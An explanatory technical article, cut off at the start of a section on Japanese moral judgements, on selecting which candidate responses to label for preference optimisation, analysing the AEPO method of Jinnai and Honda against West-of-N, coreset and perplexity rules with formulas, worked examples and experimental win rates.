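# Choosing which responses to label when aligning a language model with few annotations

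## How preference data are collected and what the labels cost

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. A developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then trains it further on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and only then collects preferences. The fine-tuned model, called the SFT model, is the starting point for preference optimisation and usually the baseline too. Researchers often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to the SFT model's.

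Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Even so, he puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, for labels that arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The only cost of generating a response is running the model, so a developer can generate far more responses than annotators can read, and someone has to choose which ones to label.

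### One prompt through the pipeline

For a prompt such as "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", the SFT model generates N candidate responses, and a selection rule picks k of them. An annotator judges those k, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses of a preference pair. Usually k = 2, so the annotator only says which of two answers is better. The developer repeats this for the remaining prompts, and the resulting triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response form the preference dataset. Training then makes each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

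The annotator may be a person or a simulated annotator, which is a reward model or language model that supplies the labels in a person's place. People can rate each response separately or compare responses directly. According to Lambert, the most common format is a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight points so that annotators could not declare a tie. Training usually keeps only which response was preferred and discards most of this detail. The "chosen" response is only the one judged better than the alternative, so a response can be chosen even when all of them are wrong.

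### Where the candidates come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The random draws provide different candidate answers to choose among, because always taking the most probable token would produce the same answer every time.

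Two settings control the draw. Temperature, written t, divides the scores u before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

At temperature t = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Setting t = 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 for the first three tokens and less than 0.01 each for the other two.

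The other setting, p, controls nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. With p = 0.9, it keeps the first three tokens in the example, because they sum to 0.95, and their probabilities rise to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. It discards the unlikely tokens because there are tens of thousands of them and together they hold a fair amount of probability, so a long text drawn from the full distribution will eventually include some and stop making sense. Always seeking the most probable text also fails. When Holtzman and colleagues tried it with GPT-2, they got passages that repeated themselves endlessly.

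These sampling settings matter for selection because they determine how much the candidate responses differ. A lower temperature tends to improve quality but reduce diversity, and a selection rule cannot add variety that sampling did not produce. Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, drew up to 128 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 with p = 0.9. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, drew 64 at temperature 0.7. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead collected one response from each of 30 models.

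### Measuring how unlike two responses are

Some selection rules need a number for how much two responses differ. The usual tool is a text embedding: a second, smaller model converts each response into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors u and v is

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

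The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Two answers that both recommend salt and cold water would be close together, and one that recommends throwing the shirt away would be farther from both.

Embeddings also reduce the computation needed to compare responses. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, noted that the earlier BERT model had to process both texts of every pair together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, it took about 5 seconds. Comparing every pair among 128 candidates involves 8,128 comparisons but only 128 embeddings.

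Researchers derive two measures from these distances. Diversity is how much the responses in a set differ from each other, and representativeness is how close the selected responses are, on average, to everything the model generated for that prompt. Neither measures quality. For example, an answer that says to use boiling water and one that says never to use it share a topic and most of their words, so they may well be close together.

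### From a judgement to a trained model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects quality with choice. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The label is therefore random when two responses are equally good. It becomes reliable when one is far better, but then anyone with a rough idea of the rewards could have guessed it. Choosing which pairs to label means weighing how reliable a label is against how much it adds to what is already known.

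One way to use the labels is to fit a reward model, a model that gives a response a score predicting how much people would like it, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores without drifting far from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The reinforcement learning problem has a known best solution π*, which multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that for the reward gives

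$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss that direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises, with $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response:

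$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

From the inside out, the terms are these:

- $\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole chosen response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the SFT model gives to it. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
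- The second logarithm is the same quantity for the rejected response. Subtracting it leaves a margin: how much further training has moved the model towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one.
- β sets the exchange rate between changes in probability and reward, and so controls how far the model may move from the SFT model. A typical value is 0.1.
- σ turns the margin into the probability that the annotator would choose as they did. The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset.

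Before the first update the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1, every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of a chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.14 and the loss for that pair falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

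The formula has no term for the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected response, or for the N − k candidates that nobody judged. Pairs with small and large gaps start with the same loss and the same weight. The size of the gap and the spread of the candidates can therefore influence training mainly through the choice of pairs.

### What a label costs

Prices for human labels vary a good deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025)

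 being also the title of its paper, spent an estimated 0.10 to 0.70 dollars on each human-annotated pair, and its annotators needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use 1.30 dollars per pair, a figure they derive from the crowdworker bill of an earlier project and which covers labour only. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators faced deliberately difficult queries with two long responses each, and a plain choice between A and B took them 419 seconds, about seven minutes.

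Generating responses costs orders of magnitude less than having people label them. Banerjee and colleagues paid 15.56 dollars to generate over 105,000 conversations with two candidate responses each, using a small model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, 128 candidates for one prompt cost about a cent. Larger models and longer responses cost more, but the cost would have to rise a great deal to match that of a human label. The difference is smaller when a language model does the labeling. Judging the same pairs this way cost 1,052.67 dollars, about 68 times as much as generating them, but that paid for 32 votes per pair. A single vote per pair would have cost only about twice as much as the generation.

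### What a budget buys

Readers can easily confuse the number of prompts, the number of candidates generated per prompt (N), and the number of responses labelled per prompt (k). "Sixty-four responses per prompt" could mean 64 responses generated, which might cost a fraction of a cent in computing, or 64 labelled, which might take someone a morning. Jinnai and Honda generate 128 candidates per prompt and label two. Melikidze and colleagues generate 30 and compare rules that label two, four or all 30.

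The annotation budget is the number of responses that annotators can judge. It equals the number of prompts times k and does not depend on N. A budget of 2,000 judgements covers 1,000 prompts with two labelled responses each, or 250 prompts with eight. Prices are usually quoted per pair, so the 1,000 pairs in the first case cost $1,300 at the estimate of $1.30 per pair. The budget calculation assumes that cost grows linearly with the number of responses judged, so eight responses cost four times as much as two. Jinnai and Honda make the same assumption, though they doubt that ranking many responses is that easy.

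West-of-N, as Jinnai and Honda use the name, is the rule that uses the most of such an annotation budget. It labels all N candidates and trains on the best and the worst, so k equals N. Pace and colleagues, who coined the name from "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N", use a version in which no person reads the new responses. They train a preference model on existing human labels, and the model picks the best and the worst of 64 candidates through a tournament.

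Labelling more candidates does widen the quality gap, but with diminishing returns. If quality follows a normal distribution across candidates and the annotator makes no mistakes, the expected distance between best and worst grows like this:

| Responses labelled per prompt | Prompts covered by 2,000 judgements | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.13 |
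| 4 | 500 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 250 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 125 | 3.53 |

Labeling 16 responses per prompt instead of eight doubles the number of labels each prompt needs and widens the gap by about a quarter. At N = 128, the budget covers 15 prompts. West-of-N also keeps only one pair per prompt, although a full ranking of eight responses contains 28 pairs. The 250 prompts therefore yield 250 training pairs, while the same budget would have yielded 1,000 at two labels per prompt. Whether wider gaps make up for fewer prompts has to be tested.

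### Which responses should be judged?

Researchers have given five main answers:

- Label responses that are typical of what the model generates but unlike each other, which is the approach of Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), the method of Jinnai and Honda.
- Label pairs with a wide gap in quality, on the view of Melikidze and colleagues that the difference between two responses matters more than how good either of them is.
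- Label pairs the model is unsure about, because those are the labels that nobody could have predicted.
- Label pairs drawn at random, since, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports, a more elaborate rule may bring little or no benefit.
- Generate candidates that differ in the first place, so that even a simple selection rule has varied responses to work with.

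## Labelling responses that are typical of the model but unlike each other

Suppose the model has generated 128 answers to the question about the wine stain, and the budget lets an annotator read two. AEPO picks the two from their wording alone. Ideally, according to Jinnai and Honda, the labels on these two would let one estimate the reward of the other 126. An unread answer is probably about as good as the labelled answer it closely resembles. The two labelled answers should therefore be similar to many of the others, but different enough from each other that each unread answer clearly resembles one of them more.

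AEPO never computes that estimate. DPO trains only on the labelled pair, so the ideal is just an argument for labelling one pair rather than another.

### The algorithm

AEPO takes a list of prompts with their N candidates, an annotator and the number k to label per prompt. It then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty preference dataset.
2. Take the next prompt and its N candidates.
3. Score every possible set of k candidates with the objective below, and keep the set with the highest score.
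4. Have the annotator judge those k responses, and make the best one the chosen response.
5. Make the worst one the rejected response.
6. Add the prompt and the two responses to the dataset, and go back to step 2 until no prompts are left.

Only step 3 is new. Steps 4 and 5 apply West-of-N to k responses instead of N, so AEPO is the same as West-of-N when k = N. In the method's software package, which Ecosyste.ms' *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization* documents, N and k are separate settings, and setting them to the same number gives West-of-N. When k is above 2, the annotator also judges responses that end up neither chosen nor rejected. The package can keep the full ranking for training methods that can use it.

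Because step 3 needs no labels, a developer can select the responses for all prompts in advance and send them to the annotators in one batch. Jinnai and Honda count this as an advantage. People can inspect the whole dataset before training starts, and several models can share it, whereas selection by uncertainty usually serves one particular model.

### The objective

Write C for the N candidates, Y for a set of k of them, and d for the distance between two responses. Representativeness is minus the average distance from each selected response to all the candidates, added up over the selected responses:

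$$f_{\mathrm{rep}}(Y) = -\sum_{y \in Y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in C} d(y, y')$$

Diversity adds up the distances among the selected responses and divides by k:

$$f_{\mathrm{div}}(Y) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{y \in Y} \; \sum_{y' \in Y,\, y' \neq y} d(y, y')$$

AEPO selects the set Y with the largest value of $f_{\mathrm{rep}}(Y) + \lambda f_{\mathrm{div}}(Y)$, where λ sets how much diversity counts. For k = 2 the double sum in $f_{\mathrm{div}}$ counts the same distance twice and then halves it. If $\bar d(a)$ is the mean distance from response a to all N candidates, the score of a pair is

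$$\text{score}(a,b) = -\bar d(a) - \bar d(b) + \lambda\, d(a,b)$$

Jinnai and Honda tried λ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. They recommend 1, but leave open how to find a good value for a new dataset. The effect of λ also depends on k, because the representativeness term adds up k mean distances, while $f_{\mathrm{div}}$ amounts to k − 1 times the average distance within the set. At λ = 1, diversity has half the weight of representativeness when k = 2 and seven eighths of it when k = 8, so a value tuned on pairs may not suit larger sets.

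These formulas differ slightly from the printed ones. The published definition of $f_{\mathrm{rep}}$ has one minus sign in front of the sum and another inside it. The two cancel, so following the definition literally would select the responses farthest from everything else. The restatement directly below it has a single minus sign and agrees with the formula above. The accompanying sentence describes the term as an average distance, but it is minus that average. The restatement also divides a sum over N − 1 other candidates by N, which makes a difference of less than 1% at N = 128.

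The earlier version of the paper, *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024), confirms which sign is right. Its objective uses similarities u instead of distances. It takes the selected responses' average similarity to the other candidates and subtracts λ times the similarity within the selected set. Replacing u with 1 − d gives the formulas above plus a constant that is the same for every set of k responses, so both versions select the same responses.

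### A worked example with four candidates

Suppose the model has produced four answers about the wine stain. A and B both recommend salt and cold water in nearly the same words, C recommends vinegar, and D recommends throwing the shirt away. Let the distances be AB = 0.1, AC = 0.5, BC = 0.4, AD = 0.9, BD = 0.8 and CD = 0.7. A's distances to the others add up to 1.5, and dividing by N = 4 gives a mean of 0.375. The means for B, C and D are 0.325, 0.4 and 0.6. B is the most typical answer because it has the lowest mean, and D is the outlier because it has the highest.

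| Pair | Sum of the two mean distances | Distance between the two | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.4 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.700 | 0.1 | **−0.700** | −0.660 | −0.600 |
| B, C | 0.725 | 0.4 | −0.725 | **−0.565** | −0.325 |
| A, C | 0.775 | 0.5 | −0.775 | −0.575 | −0.275 |
| B, D | 0.925 | 0.8 | −0.925 | −0.605 | −0.125 |
| A, D | 0.975 | 0.9 | −0.975 | −0.615 | **−0.075** |
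| C, D | 1.000 | 0.7 | −1.000 | −0.720 | −0.300 |

At λ = 0, AEPO selects responses only for typicality, so it picks A and B, and the annotator has to choose between two versions of the same advice. With real candidates, for a prompt that asked for a paraphrase of a sentence about a long cold spell, AEPO at λ = 0 selected two identical responses. Labelling such a pair is wasted effort because the DPO margin between identical responses is always 0, so the label cannot change the model.

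At λ = 0.4, AEPO selects B and C, which give different advice but are both fairly typical. At λ = 1, it selects A and D. In this example, the selection changes at λ ≈ 0.08 and again at λ = 0.5. Every positive value that Jinnai and Honda tried was 0.5 or higher.

### Why λ = 1 favours the extremes

The triangle inequality explains the choice of A and D. It holds for a distance if a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so that d(a, y) + d(y, b) is at least d(a, b) for any response y. At λ = 1 one can rewrite the score of a pair as

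$$\text{score}(a,b) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{y \in C} \big[\, d(a,y) + d(y,b) - d(a,b) \,\big]$$

Each bracket is the extra distance in going from a to b through y. No bracket can be negative, so the score cannot exceed zero. It reaches zero when every other candidate lies exactly between the two selected ones. Going from A to D through B adds nothing, because 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and going through C adds 0.3. A quarter of 0.3 is 0.075, the size of the score in the table. If all the candidates lay along a line, AEPO at λ = 1 would select the two ends, which are the least typical responses.

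Whether an outlying response is selected depends on λ as well as on its distance from the others. Suppose a large set of candidates contains one response at the same distance t from all the others. Including it in the pair lowers representativeness by about t and adds λt for diversity, which is a net loss if λ < 1 and a net gain if λ > 1. At λ = 1 the two changes cancel, and the outlier is selected only if other candidates lie roughly between it and the other response in the pair.

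Jinnai and Honda use cosine distance, for which the triangle inequality can fail, but the score at λ = 1 still has a simple form. Scale all embeddings to length 1 and let m be their average over the N candidates. Then

$$\text{score}(a,b) = -(a-m)\cdot(b-m) - \big(1-\lVert m\rVert^2\big)$$

The last term is the same for every pair. AEPO therefore favours two responses whose embeddings differ from the average in opposite directions. For given opposite directions, larger differences score higher, so the pair is "typical" only in a loose sense.

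In one of Jinnai and Honda's examples, the prompt asked for two sentences that both mean "He went to the store". At λ = 1, AEPO paired a stilted answer about a "subject" who goes to a "destination" with a rambling one that ends by asking whether the store has fresh fruit. An annotator can easily tell these apart, but comparing them may provide little information about the ordinary answers the model usually gives.

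### Do the two heuristics hold?

Labelling typical responses relies on the assumption that similar texts earn similar rewards. This is probably about right for most changes of wording, but not when a small change matters a great deal. Two proofs may differ by only one digit and have nearly identical embeddings, yet an annotator who checks the working will accept one and reject the other. A label on the correct proof would then be misleading about the incorrect one. AEPO is also unlikely to select both proofs for labelling, because the distance between them adds almost nothing to the score, even though comparing them would isolate the mistake better than any other comparison.

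Even if similar texts did earn similar rewards, the sum of distances is a strange way to measure how much the labels reveal about a candidate. Suppose one labelled response is an exact copy of the candidate and another is at distance 0.9, for a sum of 0.9. Two labelled responses at distance 0.4 each give a smaller sum, 0.8, so the heuristic treats them as more informative. But the exact copy has the same reward as the candidate, so its label is the most informative one available. The distance to the nearest labelled response would account for this.

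Jinnai and Honda favour diversity because if a candidate y is equally far from both labelled responses, a and b, its distances don't show which of them it resembles in quality. They therefore want the difference |d(y, a) − d(y, b)| to be large. By the triangle inequality, this difference is at most d(a, b), so it is always small when a and b are close, but it can also be small when they are far apart. With A and D labelled, the difference is 0.7 for B but only 0.2 for C, even though A and D are 0.9 apart.

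Jinnai and Honda concede that this explanation is intuitive and offers no theoretical guarantee, since many distances used for text violate the triangle inequality. The cosine distance they use violates it too. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the middle vector is 0.29 from each of the others, but the outer two are 1 apart, which is more than the sum of the two smaller distances, 0.59.

The printed inequality needs one more repair. It adds up the differences over all N candidates and divides by k², and with that divisor it is false for A and B in the example: the left side is 0.2 and the right side 0.1. Dividing by N times k makes it correct:

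$$\frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{y \in C} \; \sum_{a \in Y} \; \sum_{b \in Y,\, b \neq a} \big| d(y,a) - d(y,b) \big| \;\le\; f_{\mathrm{div}}(Y)$$

Both sides are then 0.1 for A and B. The slip doesn't affect which responses AEPO selects, because the inequality only motivates the diversity term.

### Where the objective comes from

AEPO borrows its formula from a method for deciding what a model should output. The most probable text is a poor choice here too: in one translation experiment it was frequently an empty sentence. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws many outputs at random and returns the one that is most similar, on average, to the rest. In the notation of Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, with C as the sampled texts and u as a similarity score,

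$$h^{\mathrm{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y \in C} u(h, y)$$

The "risk" is the expected loss from returning h when the right output may be any of the others. Ideally the average would weight each text by how likely people are to write it, and the model's own distribution stands in for that. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) points out two approximations in the formula. The formula uses a sample instead of all possible texts, and it estimates each text's probability from that sample. The paper replaces that estimate with the probability the model assigns, while AEPO keeps the plain average.

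When several outputs are needed, the k texts with the highest average similarity tend to be near-duplicates, like A and B in the example at λ = 0. Jinnai and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for similarity among the selected texts, a method they call diverse MBR decoding. Jinnai and Honda used the same objective in 2024 to choose which responses to label.

The name of the first term did change. In 2024 it was "quality", because MBR decoding had produced good text in translation, summarisation and image captioning. By 2025 the same quantity had become "representativeness", which describes it better. Good translations of a sentence resemble each other, so the one most like the rest is probably good. Good short stories may have very little in common. And if a model usually makes a certain mistake, its most typical answer will contain it. (Whether the candidates come from the model being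 trained is a separate matter.)

With 128 candidates and k = 2, Jinnai and Honda score every pair. But the number of sets grows roughly as N to the power k, so 128 candidates give about 10.7 million sets of four and 1.4 trillion sets of eight. For larger k, they suggest the greedy search from diverse MBR decoding, which adds one response at a time and always takes the one that raises the objective most. Once all the pairwise distances are known, selecting eight responses this way takes fewer than a thousand evaluations.

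The greedy search may miss the best set. It begins with the most typical response, since a single response has no diversity to measure. In the example at λ = 1, it begins with B and adds D, which score −0.125, while A and D together score higher, at −0.075. For diverse MBR decoding, Jinnai and colleagues give a guarantee that the greedy result reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, provided that similarities are positive and λ is small enough that adding a text never lowers the objective.

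### Two alternatives that also need no labels

Jinnai and Honda compare AEPO with coreset selection, which chooses the labelled set so that no candidate is far from it. The rule goes back to Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, who wanted to know which images to label when training an image classifier. They cast the task as the k-centre problem, which asks for the k points that make the largest distance from any point to its nearest selected point as small as possible:

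$$Y = \arg\min_{Y \subseteq C,\ |Y| = k} \; \max_{y \in C} \; \min_{y' \in Y} d(y, y')$$

Sener and Savarese call that largest distance the covering radius and prove that it limits how much worse a model can do on the whole dataset than on the labelled part. They assume that the model fits the labelled images perfectly and that small changes to an image cause only proportionally small changes in its loss and its likely label (a Lipschitz condition). The Lipschitz condition is close to the assumption that similar texts earn similar rewards, and both would fail if one wrong digit made a mathematical proof invalid.

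In the four-candidate example, the k-centre rule selects B and D. A is then 0.1 from B and C is 0.4 from B, so every candidate is within 0.4 of a selected one. This pair is never the only best choice under AEPO, though it ties with three other pairs at λ = 0.5. The k-centre rule selects one response from the middle of the cluster and another to cover the region that the cluster does not. AEPO selects two responses from the cluster when λ is small and the two extremes when λ is large.

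Solving the k-centre problem exactly is hard in general, so Sener and Savarese also give a greedy method that repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already selected. Its covering radius is at most twice the best possible. Jinnai and Honda use this greedy method. With k = 2, it pairs a starting response with the candidate farthest from it, which is always D when the method starts from A, B or C. One bizarre candidate can therefore take half of the annotation budget for a prompt. Sener and Savarese knew of this weakness and let a refined version of their method leave up to one point in 10,000 uncovered, but with only 128 candidates, that limit is too low to leave out even one.

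K-medoids clustering, which Jinnai and colleagues tried for decoding, is a related method that is less prone to outliers. It minimises the total distance from the candidates to their nearest selected response instead of the largest distance. In the example it also selects B and D, with a total of 0.5. In theory, this objective is closer than AEPO's to the ideal of estimating every candidate's reward, because it counts only the distance to each candidate's nearest labelled response. Sener and Savarese found a similar clustering rule ineffective on images, and suspected that it kept choosing images from regions that their initial random labels already covered. That explanation would not apply to a new prompt with no labelled responses.

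One version of *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) uses clustering for a different purpose. *AMPO* trains on one good response and several bad ones per prompt. This version groups the candidates by embedding and takes the lowest-rated response from each group, so that training discourages several kinds of bad answer at once. But a reward model has to rate all N candidates before the selection starts, so the method reduces training computation but not the number of labels needed.

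The other alternative in Jinnai and Honda's comparison uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a response of T tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PP}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The rule selects the candidates with the highest and lowest perplexity for labelling. It needs only one number per response, with no embeddings or pairwise distances. Jinnai and Honda borrowed the idea from work that used perplexity to filter training text. Perplexity is a crude measure of how much answers differ. Two responses with the same advice can have very different perplexities if one of them is oddly phrased. Conflicting advice can also have similar perplexity, since "use boiling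 water" may be about as probable as "use cold water".

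## What the experiments with typical and dissimilar responses found

Jinnai and Honda compared AEPO with random pairs, West-of-N, coreset selection and the perplexity rule. In the main experiments, they used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) instead of human annotators to label the responses, and a different reward model, Eurus, to evaluate the results.

The language model was Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It wrote up to 128 candidate responses per prompt, each selection rule picked from them, and OASST labeled which of the picked responses were better. DPO then trained the same model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The trained model and the SFT model answered a separate set of prompts, and Eurus scored both answers. Jinnai and Honda repeated the main runs three times.

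All the rules had the same annotation budget of two judgements per available prompt. West-of-N labels all N responses to a prompt, so it could use only half of the prompts with N = 4, a quarter with N = 8 and one in 64 with N = 128. AEPO saves labels but not computation. Selecting pairs for all the training data took about 49 hours on a small graphics processor, while one DPO run took under an hour on a much larger one.

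### General instructions

The main test used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests to an assistant. The table gives win rates over the SFT model in percent, with standard deviations across the three runs for Eurus. The AlpacaFarm win rates that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper are identical. Jinnai and Honda added the coreset and perplexity results in 2025.

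| Selection rule | Prompts used | Eurus | PairRM | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair, p = 0.8 | all | 57.9 ± 0.8 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Random pair, p = 0.9 | all | 57.1 ± 0.7 | 55.5 | 59.7 |
| Random pair, p = 1.0 | all | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| West-of-N, N = 4 | 1/2 | 58.2 ± 1.1 | 56.6 | 60.3 |
| West-of-N, N = 8 | 1/4 | 58.0 ± 0.6 | 56.0 | 60.6 |
| West-of-N, N = 128 | 1/64 | 52.9 ± 0.2 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
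| Coreset | all | 57.7 ± 0.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| Perplexity | all | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 54.2 | 60.1 |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | all | 55.3 ± 1.1 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | all | 60.3 ± 0.2 | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | all | 60.3 ± 0.5 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| AEPO, λ = 2 | all | 59.8 ± 1.0 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| West-of-N, N = 128, with 64 times the labels | all | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 64.2 | 70.1 |

When Eurus scores the responses, AEPO at λ = 0.5 or 1 is about two points ahead of West-of-N with N = 4, the best of the other rules on this budget, and nearly three points ahead of the average random pair. With PairRM, a model that compares two answers directly, the lead over West-of-N is only 0.4 points at λ = 1, and AEPO is slightly behind at λ = 0.5. OASST also supplied the training labels, so its column mostly measures how well the trained model learned to produce responses that OASST scores highly. Only AEPO with λ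 = 1 is ahead of every equal-budget rule on all three measures.

A lead of two points is also less certain than the small standard deviations suggest, because they measure variation between the three runs but not how much the result depends on the choice of test prompts. For a single run on 1,000 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing all the rules on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise than that, but probably not precise enough to establish a two-point difference. The average Eurus scores behind the win rates are even closer, at 1,105 ± 15 for AEPO at λ = 1 and 1,089 ± 18 for random pairs at p = 0.8.

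West-of-N with 128 candidates scores 52.9% on the common budget and 67.3% with 64 times as many labels. The wide gap between the best and worst of 128 responses therefore helps, but not when finding them leaves so few prompts to train on. Jinnai and Honda also varied N on the fixed budget. West-of-N's average reward fell from N = 8 onwards, while AEPO's rose as it had more candidates.

AEPO gave about three quarters of the benefit of doubling the number of labels by Eurus's scores, and a little under 40% by PairRM's. The comparison uses a single run of West-of-N with N = 4 on all the prompts, which takes twice the labels. By Eurus's scores, that run had a win rate of 61.4%, which is 4.3 points above random pairs at p = 0.9. AEPO at λ = 1 gained 3.2 points over the same baseline without any extra labels.

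### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The next test used hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people either wanted help or tried to provoke harmful answers. Jinnai and Honda trained on 5,000 prompts of each kind and tested on 1,000 of each. West-of-N with N = 8 had only 2,500 of the 10,000 training prompts. The win rates are again Eurus's:

| Selection rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
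|---|---|---|
| Random pair, p = 0.9 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| West-of-N, N = 4 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| West-of-N, N = 8 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | 68.0 | 80.1 |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| AEPO, λ = 2 | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| West-of-N, N = 128, with 64 times the labels | 65.3 | 72.5 |

In 2024, Jinnai and Honda ran AEPO on these data only at λ = 1, and West-of-N with N = 8 did better on helpfulness with a quarter of the prompts. They suggested that a model can learn to be helpful from a small set of very good answers but needs a larger and more varied set to learn to be harmless. In the runs they added in 2025, AEPO at λ = 0.5 did best on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which weakens this explanation.

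In the new results, though, the win rate is lowest at λ = 1 on both datasets, and on harmlessness the settings on either side are six and eight points higher. This is odd because raising λ can only make the selected pairs less typical and more unlike each other, or leave them unchanged, so one would expect the win rate to rise, fall or peak somewhere in between. The λ = 1 figures are unchanged from 2024, while those for the other two settings first appear in 2025. A change in the set-up between the two could have produced the dip, but the paper mentions none.

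There is no dip when PairRM is the judge. AEPO's win rates on harmlessness go from 69.7% to 68.8% to 67.9% as λ increases, and λ = 0.5 is only two points ahead of West-of-N with N = 4, compared with nearly 11 under Eurus. Because the very large improvement under Eurus mostly disappears under PairRM, it is a weak basis for preferring λ = 0.5.

AEPO also had three settings here, while most of its competitors had one, so picking the best of the three after seeing the test results overstates its advantage. A developer who followed Jinnai and Honda's advice and used λ = 1 would have gained 0.6 points over random pairs on helpfulness and 3.3 on harmlessness.

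At λ = 0.5, AEPO beats West-of-N even when West-of-N uses 64 times as many labels. Jinnai and Honda suspect overoptimisation. The response that a reward model scores highest out of 128 may be a degenerate text that scores well only because of the model's errors. If so, the result partly reflects the weaknesses of the OASST reward model, and a human annotator might not make the same mistakes.

### Japanese moral judgements

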